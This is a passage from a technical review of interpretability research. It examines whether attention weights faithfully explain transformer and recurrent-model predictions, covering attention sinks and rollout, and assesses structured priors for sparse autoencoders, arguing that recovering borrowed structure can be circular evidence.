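S2AE keeps latents closer to the regions it was given with little loss in reconstruction, which may be useful to someone who wants tidier visual explanations. At layer 5, both vision scores, the language score of multimodal latents and the number of matching themes also rose, which is encouraging. But these experiments provide no independent support for the claim that the regions are the model's own concepts. They lack a control in which an S2AE is trained with the same penalties on shuffled groups, which would show how much of each gain depends on the attention regions and how much any grouping would have produced.

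## Borrowing attention: what the weights do and do not show

A method that groups image patches by attention, such as S2AE, assumes that a large weight between two patches marks a connection the target model uses. If the weights have little bearing on what the model computes, groups built from them may have little bearing on it too. The debate over this assumption began in language processing, where researchers often explained a model's answer with a heatmap of its attention weights.

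### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, worked mainly with recurrent networks, which process a text word by word. Their encoder ran over each text in both directions and produced one vector $h_t$ per word, so each vector also carried information about the words around it. A single attention layer averaged these vectors, and a final layer turned the average into a prediction:

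$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights $\alpha_t$ explain the prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

They ranked the words of each text by attention and by the size of the gradient, then compared the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On film reviews $\tau$ averaged about 0.44, which means the rankings agreed on 72% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. It was 0.07 for one class of newsgroup posts and about zero on one question-answering task. Rankings based on deleting one word at a time gave similarly weak correlations with attention. But when the encoder processed each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to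 between 0.50 and 0.79. Much of the mismatch therefore seems to arise because the recurrent encoder mixes the words before the attention layer weights them.

Next they shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times while keeping the word vectors fixed. For many texts, the typical change in the prediction was small, even when one word had held most of the attention. But shuffling changed the prediction a lot for hospital notes that the model classified as showing diabetes, probably because a few words are enough to identify the condition.

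They also searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights were highest on "waste" and the new ones on "was", but the prediction stayed the same.

The formula shows why it is so easy to change the weights without changing the prediction. If $s_t = \theta \cdot h_t$ is the score of word $t$, the prediction depends only on the single number $\sum_t \alpha_t s_t$. An average film review has 179 words, so its weights can vary in 178 independent ways, and keeping the prediction fixed rules out only one of them. If the encoder has spread the evidence of "waste" to its neighbours, moving weight among these words barely changes the prediction.

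Attention's low agreement with gradients is limited evidence against it, because gradients are not a ground truth for importance either, as Jain and Wallace acknowledge. *Order in the Court* (2021) found that explanation methods in general tend to disagree. Still, gradients and word deletion agreed with each other more than either agreed with attention, by 0.2 to 0.25 on average.

### Removing what gets the most attention

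In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) intervened on the model, so they did not have to choose a reference measure. They set some attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to one, and checked whether the predicted class changed. In models that attend to whole sentences, they zeroed the weight of the sentence with the most attention and, separately, the weight of a random other sentence. In 84% to 90% of documents, neither change affected the predicted class. When only one did, it was usually zeroing the weight of the top sentence.

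They then removed items one at a time, in the order given by different rankings, until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Ranking by attention did better than a random order, but ranking by the gradient with respect to each weight did better still. In each of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. In models without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better, which again suggests that mixing is the cause.

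This result is harder to dismiss than a low correlation, because both rankings were tested against the actual effect of removal. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance, so someone who borrows it gets some real information and a good deal of error.

### Four tests in reply

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the correlation results convincing but objected to the shuffled and adversarial weights. A trained network computes its attention weights from its input, and the rest of the network has adapted to those weights. Jain and Wallace replaced the weights separately for each text, so they hadn't shown that any single network would produce the alternatives.

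Their simplest check was to train the same models with uniform attention weights. On two news datasets, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with 1 as perfect) barely fell, from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. They dropped both datasets because a model that doesn't need attention would be expected to be insensitive to the weights. On the diabetes notes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

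They also retrained the models with eight random seeds to see how much attention varies when nobody is trying to change it. It was fairly stable on short film-review sentences, but on notes for patients without diabetes it varied so much that the adversarial weights no longer looked unusual.

To test whether the attention weights were useful, they froze the recurrent model's weights and gave them to a much simpler network that processes each word on its own. The table shows the simpler network's F1 scores with weights from four sources.

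| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Frozen from the recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Frozen from a trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the simple network performed better with the recurrent model's attention weights than with weights it learned itself. The recurrent model's weights must therefore contain information about which words matter that is useful outside that model.

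The adversary in the last row is a whole network, trained to match the original model's predictions while moving its attention away:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

Here $a$ is the adversary and $b$ is the original. TVD measures the distance between their predictions, and KL measures the difference between their attention weights. On film reviews, one adversary reached an F1 of 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between their attention weights was 0.615, where 0.69 means no overlap. But the simple network performed poorly with adversarial weights on every dataset except anemia, and on two of them it did worse than with uniform weights.

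### What an explanation has to be

Both papers can be right because they use different standards for an explanation. Jain and Wallace want an explanation to be exclusive: if other weights would have given the same answer, nobody can say that the model gave its answer because it attended to these words. Wiegreffe and Pinter treat attention as one of several possible explanations. They accept the exclusive standard for anyone who wants a faithful account of how the model works, and they show with their own adversaries that attention can fail it. But they think alternatives are no objection to a plausible account that helps a person make sense of a prediction.

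Experiments with people give conflicting results on whether attention helps them. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022) tested explanations in extensive human studies and concluded that attention cannot serve as one. *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021) cites manual tests in which attention closely matched human judgements, and work in which the weights mattered much more when the task was to compare two texts. The disagreement may therefore come partly from the choice of task, a view that *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) also finds in later work on the debate.

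Attention groups need only be plausible if they are used just to make latents easier to name. Claiming that they are the model's own units requires stronger evidence. That claim depends on whether the attention weights could change without changing the network's later activations. If they could, groups drawn from the weights partly reflect details that the rest of the network ignores. Whether another network could do the same task with different attention matters less, because the explainer describes this network.

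### From recurrent networks to transformers

The numbers from 2019 don't apply to transformers. The models tested then had one or two attention layers, and the layer being tested fed almost directly into the answer. A transformer has dozens of layers with many heads each, and it moves information between positions only through attention, so the uniform weights that worked on news articles would probably ruin it.

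The problem of mixing does transfer, and it should get worse with depth. By the middle of a transformer, the vector at a patch contains information from many other patches. A large weight on that position shows that the head took information from it, but that information may not be about what the patch depicts.

The weights can also be changed here without changing the output, though less freely, because a head outputs a vector instead of a single score. If the vector has 128 entries and the image has 576 patches, keeping the output fixed imposes at most 128 conditions on 575 free weights. This leaves at least 447 independent directions in which the weights can change slightly without affecting what the head adds. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection applies here too, since the model's queries and keys may be unable to produce the changed weights.

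A token's contribution also depends on its value vector, since a large weight on a tiny vector adds almost nothing. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) therefore proposes measuring the length of the product, $\lVert \alpha_{t,t'}\, f(x_{t'}) \rVert$, where $f(x_{t'})$ is the value vector after the head's output matrix. For example, a weight of 0.6 on a vector of length 0.1 gives 0.06, while a weight of 0.05 on a vector of length 4 gives 0.2. Length can still overstate a contribution's effect, because two long contributions can cancel each other out or point in directions that later layers ignore.

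### Attention rollout

Another correction follows attention through the layers. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) introduced *attention rollout*, which averages the heads of each layer into a matrix $\bar{A}^{(\ell)}$, adds a term for the part of each vector that passes through the layer unchanged, and multiplies the results:

$$\hat{A}^{(\ell)} = 0.5\,\bar{A}^{(\ell)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{(L)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(1)}$$

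The entry $R_{i,j}$ estimates how much of input piece $j$ has reached position $i$. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) supports this method by arguing that the attention matrices govern how information moves during the model's own computation, while gradient methods are approximations made afterwards. According to *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023), attention traced this way through the layers also agrees better with gradient measures than raw attention does.

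But the formula assumes an equal split between the old vector and the new information, and it leaves out value vectors and everything that happens between attention layers. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses rollout to describe how attention spreads, not the exact changes in the model's activations. Rollout also doesn't account for which answer the model gives. *AtMan* (2023), which explains outputs by manipulating attention and observing the effect, adapted rollout to a text-generating model and found large artefacts at the last two image patches. On a question-answering dataset, rollout reached a precision of 23.1, against 73.7 for AtMan. The comparison favours the paper's own method, and rollout's inventors designed it for classifiers, but S2AE's target is also a text-generating model.

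### Attention sinks

In most transformers, a few tokens receive a large share of attention regardless of their content. These *attention sinks* are often the first token of a text or a punctuation mark. A head's weights must add up to one, even when no token contains information useful to the head. Weight on a sink with a very small value vector has little effect on the head's output.

In vision transformers, similarly, some patches have unusually long activation vectors and draw a lot of attention, though most of them lie in uninformative background. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found the same behaviour in vision-language models. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, some patches received high attention from almost every word, whether the word was "knife" or "cup". These patches had extreme values in the same two entries of the activation vector as the language model's own text sinks.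 Blocking attention to them barely changed performance, but blocking the same number of random patches caused a significant drop.

Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, measured the problem in ten newer vision-language models. They counted a patch as a sink if it received at least 100 times its equal share of the question's attention to the image and lay outside the object the question was about. Qwen3-VL-8B had about four such patches per image, and they held 66% of the attention to the image at the layer where sinks were strongest. In four models, including this one, sinks held 29% to 77% of that attention but supplied only 3% to 16% of the length of the attention output. Raw attention maps for these models therefore overstate how much the sinks contribute to that output.

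A sink patch draws attention because its key points in nearly the same direction as the text sink's key. When Zhang and colleagues gave eight random patches the text sink's key, those patches received 91% to 97% of the attention to the image. When they removed the shared direction from real sink patches, the attention returned to the text sink, and accuracy changed by at most three points.

Whether sinks appear seems to depend on the language model. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B share a vision encoder, but sinks received 2% of the attention to the image in the first, built on Qwen2.5, and 24% in the second, built on Qwen3. S2AE's target belongs to the Qwen2.5 generation, so it may have few sinks of this type, though it was not among the ten models. These figures describe attention from the question to the image, whereas clustering patches uses attention among the patches.

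Removing sinks automatically can discard tokens the model uses, as it does in Gemma-4. Most of Gemma-4's layers attend only to nearby tokens, so the question can't reach the text sink, and image patches act as sinks instead. These patches have value vectors of ordinary length, and removing them changed the output far more than removing sinks did in the other models.

### One sink in a small clustering

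In a simple example, an image has two patches showing a dog, two showing a ball and one showing sky, and we average the attention of two layers. In the content layer, each dog or ball patch gives 0.5 of its attention to itself, 0.4 to the other patch of the same object and 0.1 to the sky. In the sink layer, each dog patch gives 0.9 to the sky and each ball patch gives 0.8, and each gives the rest to itself. The sky patch attends only to itself. As in S2AE, the similarity of two patches is the sum of the attention weights between them in both directions.

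| Pair | Content layer | Sink layer | Average | Average, value-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and dog | 0.8 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Ball and ball | 0.8 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Dog and sky | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Ball and sky | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.045 |
| Dog and ball | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

We now merge the most similar clusters, using the average similarity between their members, until three are left. With the content layer alone, the three clusters are the dog, the ball and the sky. With both layers averaged, a dog patch first merges with the sky, at a similarity of 0.50. The other dog patch then joins them, because its average similarity to the pair is $(0.40 + 0.50)/2 = 0.45$, higher than the 0.40 between the two ball patches. The three clusters are now the dog with the sky, one half of the ball, and the other half.

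Training an SAE on these groups with S2AE's penalties would favor latents that copy the mistake. The group penalty is $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$ for one latent on the dog and the sky, but $\sqrt{2} + 1 \approx 2.41$ for separate latents. The exclusive penalty is 4 for one latent on the whole ball, but 2 for a separate latent on each half. A score based on the same groups would give the dog-and-sky latent a perfect overlap of 1 and a latent for the dog alone 0.67.

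The last column assumes that the sky's value vector has length 0.1 and the others length 1. Value-weighting then restores the correct groups. Rollout would make the problem worse. If every patch gives 80% of its attention to a sink at each layer, and the sink attends only to itself, rollout attributes $1 - 0.6^5$, or 92%, of each patch's content to the sink after five layers.

### Does attention predict causal effect?

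Without the sinks, attention in vision-language models locates objects fairly well. Before Zhang and colleagues removed the sinks, the most-attended patch was never inside the object that the question asked about in any of the four models. Afterwards, it was inside that object in 16% to 72% of images, depending on the model. They also gave each model a second, closer view of the region with the most attention. For Qwen3-VL-8B, this region missed the object 78% of the time with the raw map and 10% with the cleaned one.

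However, attention can locate the object without controlling the answer. When they forced the freed attention onto the image, attention to the object rose up to 2.6-fold, but accuracy stayed the same. Kang and colleagues did get better answers by moving attention from sinks to other patches in selected heads only, but the gains were usually small. LLaVA-1.5-7B, for example, went from 62.0 to 63.5 on one standard benchmark.

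*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why language models told not to use a certain word sometimes use it anyway, found even less of a link. The forbidden word in the instruction received 0.011 of the attention when the model failed and 0.012 when it obeyed. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. These figures are averages over all heads and layers, so they could hide a difference in a few heads, but a builder who borrows averaged attention would miss it too.

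### Making the model's attention sparse

Instead of building structure into the explainer, a researcher can build it into the model. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, retrain a finished language model to use as few attention connections as possible. Each connection gets a gate that is either open or shut, with the probability of being open set by the query and the key. Training minimises the expected number of open gates, subject to a limit on the prediction error:

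$$\min_\theta \sum_\ell \mathbb{E}\big[|A_\ell|\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{CE} \le \tau$$

$|A_\ell|$ is the number of open gates in layer $\ell$, CE is the usual loss for predicting the next token, and $\tau$ is the limit. A shut gate passes on nothing, while a small softmax weight still passes on a little. The small model GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its connections and the larger OLMo-7B kept 0.44%. The team allowed the loss to rise slightly, from 3.48 to 3.50 for GPT-2 and from 2.25 to 2.29 for OLMo-7B.

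Explanations became much smaller. On a task where GPT-2 has to copy a letter, 9 heads accounted for 90% of the sparse model's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 in the original. Across all tasks, the sparse models needed 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

The retrained model really computes with the sparse connections, and the limit on the loss could have made such sparsity impossible, so the findings about that model aren't circular in the way that a match with borrowed groups is. But because the retraining rewarded small circuits, finding them afterwards is no evidence that the original model had them. Draye and colleagues infer that much of the original's computation was redundant, which is reasonable if it means that the same predictions are possible with far fewer connections. The sparse model resembles Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary on a larger scale, since it makes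 nearly the same predictions as the original with radically different attention.

### Choices for a builder who borrows attention

The SAE's layer is a natural cut-off, because attention in later layers can't have shaped the activations that the SAE describes. Averaging over all layers, as S2AE does, involves fewer decisions and smooths out noise, but it lets layers with strong sinks dominate. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that visual sinks are common in early layers and sparser in deep ones, so restricting the average to early layers makes handling sinks more important. Zhang and colleagues used two layers near the middle, where attention responded most to the question. That choice is better suited to finding the object the question asks about than to describing how patches relate to each other.

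Averaging over heads is also simple, but it mixes heads with different functions. When Kang and colleagues moved attention in every head, LLaVA-1.5-7B could no longer produce usable answers. They instead picked heads that gave at least 20% of their attention to the image and most of that to patches other than sinks. This rule doesn't depend on whether the map looks like an object. A builder who keeps the heads with the most object-like maps will get object-like groups from almost any model, so a later match with hand-drawn objects would be partly circular.

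Raw weights are the right choice for a claim about where the model sends its attention. Value-weighted attention is better for a claim about what patches contribute to each other, and it reduces the influence of most sinks without a threshold. But it also depends on the size of the activations, so it shares more with the data that the SAE reconstructs, which makes a match with the SAE less surprising.

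Before removing sinks, the builder can block them and compare the effect with blocking equally many random patches. If blocking the sinks barely changes the model's performance but blocking the random patches lowers it, removing the sinks is safe. If blocking the sinks lowers performance, as it does in Gemma-4, they belong in the groups. The removal method also needs checking, because Zhang and colleagues' edit lowered accuracy by up to seven points in two small models that already had few sinks.

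Several of these choices will be reasonable for any model, so it makes sense to compute the groups in more than one way before training anything. If two patches share a group under one reasonable choice but not another, a latent that covers both is weak evidence that the model treats them as a unit.

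## Borrowing the geometry of activations

A builder can also look for structure in the activations. Some latents tend to switch on together, some neurons are active at the same time, and neighbouring patches or words often have similar activation vectors. An ordinary SAE loss has no term for these relationships, so shuffling the patches of an image wouldn't change it. The priors in this section add a loss term that depends on how latents, neurons or positions relate to each other.

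### A prior with correlated latents

A *variational SAE* describes the expected behaviour of the latents with a probability distribution. For each latent, the encoder outputs a mean $\mu_i$ and a variance $\sigma_i^2$, then draws the latent's activation from that normal distribution. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \beta\, \text{KL}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu, \text{diag}(\sigma^2)) \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma_p)\big)$$

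The second term measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior. The off-diagonal entries of $\Sigma_p$ specify which latents should rise and fall together. An isotropic prior sets them all to zero.

If the variances are fixed, only the term $\frac{1}{2}\mu^\top \Sigma_p^{-1} \mu$ in the penalty depends on the means. For two latents whose means can each be 0 or 1, under the isotropic prior with variance 1, this term is 0.5 when one latent is active and 1 when both are. With a prior correlation of 0.8, it is 1.39 when one is active and only 0.56 when both are, so activating both incurs a smaller penalty than activating one. If that correlation came from the target model, a later report that these latents fire together would be close to circular.

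The first toy experiments with this method, in 2025, used 10,000 points made by mixing known features with a known covariance. Both the ordinary SAE and the variational version had 32 latents. In the case with a full random correlation matrix, the variational version lowered the reconstruction error from 0.032 to 0.025, but it had 15 active latents per input instead of 12. The other cases show the same pattern. More active latents usually reduce the error anyway, and neither number measures whether the latents match the true features. In the version with a full covariance matrix, training learned $\Sigma_p$ along with the dictionary, so the prior wasn't borrowed.

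Tests on language models went worse. In a follow-up from the same project, Baker, Li and colleagues (2025) concluded that the variational terms reduced performance without making latents more interpretable. Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, explained why for the isotropic prior. With fixed variance, the KL term is $\frac{1}{2}\lVert\mu\rVert^2$, an ordinary penalty on large activations. Sampling added noise that changed which latents were among the $k$ largest. Two passes over the same token shared only about 50 of their 256 active latents, compared with 32 expected by chance. The share of variance explained fell from 0.90 to 0.33, and removing the KL term hardly helped. Baker and Li did not test correlated priors, but any version that adds noise before choosing the largest latents should have the same problem.

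Baker and Li's experiment also shows how easily researchers can credit a prior with an effect it didn't have. At first, the fixed-variance variational SAE differed clearly from an ordinary SAE with the equivalent penalty, because the code for the two differed in five details, such as the initial scale of the decoder. After Baker and Li matched all five, the difference in explained variance shrank to 0.0003.

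### A prior on a graph of patches

A graph offers another way to connect activations. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, link each image patch to its neighbours on the grid. They want to prevent a latent for grass, say, from leaving holes in the lawn. Their method, Spatial-SAE, relies on the graph Laplacian $L$, a matrix for which

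$$s^\top L s = \sum_{\{i,j\}} w_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j)^2$$

where $s_i$ is a latent's activation on patch $i$, and the sum runs over linked pairs with weights $w_{ij}$. Suppose four patches lie in a row and all weights are 1. The pattern (1, 1, 0, 0) changes once and costs 1, while (1, 0, 1, 0) changes three times and costs 3.

Smoothness alone would blur small objects and edges, so Spatial-SAE splits the dictionary into smooth latents $S$ and local latents $R$. With one row per patch, its loss is

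$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert H - (S+R)D \rVert_F^2 + \lambda_S \lVert S \rVert_1 + \lambda_R \lVert R \rVert_1 + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\Big[\text{Tr}(S^\top L S) + \text{Tr}(R^\top \tilde{L} R)\Big]$$

Here $\tilde{L} = \kappa I - L$, and $\kappa$ is the largest eigenvalue of $L$. This reverses the preference for local latents. In the row of four patches, the penalty is now about 5.8 for (1, 1, 0, 0) and about 3.8 for (1, 0, 1, 0). The encoder estimates the smooth latents of a patch using only its neighbours, not the patch itself. A second encoder then encodes the remainder.

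For the first test, Mencattini and colleagues made synthetic data with known features, using a method that resembled their prior but did not sample from it. They diffused and thresholded random noise to make large regions, then added compact spots. Across 300 settings, Spatial-SAE identified the active features more accurately than an ordinary SAE in every setting for three of the four SAE types and in 85% of settings for the fourth. Its reconstruction was worse in every setting for three of the types. To isolate the effect of the spatial prior, they also trained the same two-part model with $\gamma = 0$. Compared with that model, the prior improved the F1 score by up to 6.9 percentage points.

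They then used activations from DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, and images that people had divided into labeled regions. For each class, they divided the F1 of the best single latent by the F1 of a probe trained on that class. With TopK SAEs, which keep the $k$ largest latents, this ratio rose from 57.5% to 65.4%. Another score compares how similar the latents are between patches in the same region and between equally distant patches across its border. It rose from 15.5 to 25.9, an increase that uniform blurring should not produce. The human labels were not used in training, so both scores are better evidence than S2AE's overlap with regions from its own prior. A language model also rated the activation maps as better, but this is weaker evidence because the penalty directly favours continuous maps.

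The gains came with a drop in explained variance relative to the ordinary SAE, of 0.11 for patterns that vary slowly across the image and 0.37 for the finest ones. Someone studying small objects might reasonably prefer the ordinary SAE.

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies a similar idea to text. It divides the latents into high-level and low-level ones, and a contrastive loss makes the high-level latents similar on neighbouring tokens but different across unrelated samples. Without the second requirement, constant latents would satisfy the loss perfectly. Since this loss trains the high-level latents to change slowly over a text, it is no surprise if they do, but finding that they track the text's topic could still be a discovery.

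### Blocks of directions

Some concepts seem to need more than one direction. The months of the year, for example, can form a ring in a language model's activations. Suppose a ring has radius 1 and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) must reconstruct every point to within 0.1 using one latent at a time. Ordinary latents can't be negative, so the SAE needs 32 directions, although two would be enough if it could use a pair of signed coordinates together.

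In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) prove a general version of this argument and replace single latents with groups. In Mistral-7B, the representation of months came mainly from 12 latents in an ordinary SAE, but from only two groups in their SAE. The average positions of the months in the dominant group formed a complete ring in calendar order.

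*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for vision models. Its *block-sparse featurizers* divide the code into blocks $z_g$ of $b$ numbers. One version keeps the $k$ blocks with the greatest length $\lVert z_g \rVert_2$ and sets the others to zero. The numbers in an active block can take any value, positive or negative. The block's length shows how strongly its concept is present, and the position inside the block shows which variety of the concept it is.

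On synthetic sums of lines, circles, spheres and other shapes, a single block explained an average of 93% to 97% of each shape's variance, compared with 53% for an ordinary SAE. This is a fair test of whether the method works when its assumption holds, but it can't show that a real model has blocks, because the team built the data from that assumption.

Among real models, they examined DINOv3, a newer relative of DINOv2, most closely. They measured how many bits it takes to describe an activation, counting the choice of blocks, the numbers inside them, the remaining error and the dictionary. The description was shortest with blocks of two to four dimensions. Ordinary single directions could have given the shortest description, so the result is real evidence that grouping them is more compact.

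Fel and colleagues also gave each block up to 16 dimensions and measured its stable rank, which is the total squared size of its code divided by the squared size along its largest direction. The average levelled off near 3, and they conclude that concepts in DINOv3 typically have two to four dimensions. The limit of 16 didn't cause this result, but stable rank doesn't count dimensions. A block with variance 1 in one direction and 2/15 in each of fifteen others uses all sixteen dimensions and still has a stable rank of 3.

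### Assumed structure and measured structure

These methods all build in structure, but most do not borrow it from the target model.

| Method | Structure in the prior | Where it comes from | Borrowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mencattini and colleagues | Neighbouring patches share smooth latents | The image grid | No |
| *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* | Neighbouring tokens share high-level latents | The order of the text | No |
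| Fel and colleagues | Directions come in blocks | The builder sets the size, and training finds the directions | No |
| Variational SAE with a block covariance | Certain latents rise and fall together | Similarities measured in the model | Yes |
| Graph-regularized SAE | Neurons that fire together get similar weights | Co-activation measured in the model | Yes |

The variational SAE project proposed the block covariance after measuring a toy embedding of family relations. Cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, averaged 0.72 for relations in the same category and 0.18 for relations in different categories. The proposed covariance would make latents correlate within these blocks but not between them.

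In *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering*, Yeon, Cinus and colleagues build a graph of neurons that fire together and smooth each decoder vector over it. A latent's direction should therefore give similar weights to neurons that often fire together.

The boundary is less sharp than in the table, because researchers choose their assumptions after looking at models. Mencattini and colleagues first checked that true neighbours predict a patch's activation better than random patches from the same image. Fel, Kowal and Byun write in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* that after earlier work kept finding multidimensional concepts, "we adjusted the tools to match the geometry we were seeing." They borrowed a general idea of what to look for, but not which particular directions belong together. The claim that concepts are multidimensional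 is therefore at some risk of circularity, much more than the claim that one particular block represents curves.

### Why an SAE needs some prior

The best argument for these priors is that the data alone don't determine a dictionary. Suppose two latents $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. We can replace them with $(z_1 + z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(z_1 - z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and rotate the decoder's directions to match. The new latents are also independent with variance 1, and they give the same reconstruction, so we couldn't work out which pair is right from any amount of data. Disentanglement is the attempt to separate the underlying factors of data without labels, and Locatello and colleagues (2019) showed that its success depends on assumptions that match the data.

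Sparsity is already such an assumption. If an input has $z_1 = 3$ and $z_2 = 0$, the rotated latents are both about 2.1, so two are active instead of one and the $\ell_1$ penalty rises from 3 to 4.2. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use a theorem from dictionary learning to show that exact sparsity can determine the dictionary, apart from the order and scale of its latents. But the guarantee requires perfect reconstruction and a suitable set of examples. For 16 latents with three active, the theorem's set has 940,800 examples. For 16,384 latents with 32 active, it would have more than $10^{200}$. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem still allows other assumptions to affect which dictionary a real SAE learns.

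*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur et al., 2025) goes further and argues that every SAE already assumes a geometry through its encoder. A ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from all others. A TopK SAE requires concepts to differ in angle. It also works best when all concepts have the same dimension, because it always activates the same number of latents.

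They tested the first assumption with clusters of points in a plane, each standing for one concept. A straight line could separate each outer cluster from all the others, but not the inner clusters, which were nearer the origin. For one outer cluster, the best ReLU latent reached an F1 of 1. For one inner cluster, no ReLU latent exceeded 0.5, however many latents were active. For comparison, a latent that covers a whole cluster and two others of the same size has a precision of 1/3 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.5. JumpReLU, a variant with a learned threshold for each latent, had the same limit.

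Hindupur and colleagues then designed an SAE, SpaDE, whose latents respond to the distance from a learned point. It scored 1 on both clusters, though it sometimes divided one concept into several. Clusters suit a distance-based assumption, so this result isn't evidence that SpaDE is better in general. But the ReLU SAE's failure is enough to support their argument that leaving out an explicit prior doesn't give a neutral dictionary, and that someone who knows the true geometry should use it.

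### Finding the structure again

This argument supports a prior only as far as the prior is right, and recovering the structure afterwards doesn't show that the prior is right. In the family relations example, the difference between 0.72 and 0.18 is already a finding about the embedding. Building those blocks into $\Sigma_p$ and finding them again in the latents would add almost nothing, and could make the blocks look cleaner than they were.

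As with S2AE, a control with shuffled groups would be more informative. If the measured blocks give clearly lower reconstruction error than random blocks at equal sparsity, they suit the activations better.

Better recovery of known features is a different result, because a wrong prior can make recovery worse. The calendar order of the months is one example. Dalili and Mahdavi's prior favours groups of directions, but it contains nothing about months or their order. If the twelve months were placed on a ring at random, the chance that they would be in calendar order, in either direction, would be about one in 20 million. The ring also appears in the raw activations, and moving an activation around it changes which month the model predicts. The group of directions has therefore kept a known feature together instead of creating one.

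Fel and colleagues found a similar result in InceptionV1, an older image classifier in which researchers had found separate neurons for curves at different angles. One block responds to curves at every angle, whereas an ordinary SAE trained on the same model splits the angles among many latents. The block's code also traces a closed loop as a curve rotates, but this is less informative, because any smooth response would do so when the curve returns to its starting angle.

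A block can also combine concepts that merely occur together. Suppose "beach" and "sea" are separate directions and most photographs with one also contain the other. A block of size two counts once towards the sparsity limit, while two single latents count twice, so training may put both directions in one block, which then looks like a two-dimensional concept. A researcher can check this by looking at photographs with only a beach or only the sea. If each coordinate of the block switches off without affecting the other, two concepts are the simpler explanation.

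Smooth activation maps are weak evidence of spatial structure when the method includes a smoothness penalty. Fel and colleagues also found smoother maps with a prior that does not use neighbouring patches. This is better evidence, although a block may cover an object more evenly simply because it combines several directions.

Yeon and colleagues tested whether steering with the graph-regularized SAE's directions made language models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. On Llama-3-8B, adding the graph to an otherwise identical system improved the score by 20.1 points on one benchmark and 16.8 on another. The co-activation graph doesn't contain the benchmarks' answers, so the gain is good evidence that the graph is useful for steering. But a random graph might also help by making the directions smoother. Showing that the gain comes from the model's particular pattern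 of co-activation would require a comparison with shuffled links.

### Agreement between training runs

If two SAEs start from different random weights and learn the same latents, those latents are less likely to be accidents of training. Song and colleagues pair the latents of two dictionaries one to one to maximize the average absolute cosine similarity of their directions, and use that average as the score. They cite earlier work in which as few as 30% of latents reappeared in a second run, but their own TopK SAEs reached a score of 0.80 on language model activations without any term that forced them to agree.

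In a synthetic test with 16 true features in eight dimensions, agreement between runs closely followed agreement with the true features. TopK SAEs scored 0.97 against them, and standard SAEs scored 0.63. The lower score is close to chance, since by a rough calculation two random dictionaries of this size would score about 0.6. With sixteen directions in only eight dimensions, some are likely to be similar by accident. Chance agreement is much lower in a language model with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so the 0.80 there is meaningful.

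SAEs can reconstruct activations about equally well and still learn different latents. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was close to the larger run's, but for one SAE on Gemma-2-2B only 2% of latents had a close match. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Ghosh and colleagues also describe earlier evidence that unstable latents lie in subspaces that reappear between runs. This evidence supports block priors, since a block can be stable even if the individual directions inside it are not.

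But a shared prior can produce agreement by itself. Suppose a penalty pulls a latent towards a borrowed direction $d_0$, and each run adds a random direction $e_r$ of its own. If the pull is twice as strong as the random part, the latent's direction in run $r$ is

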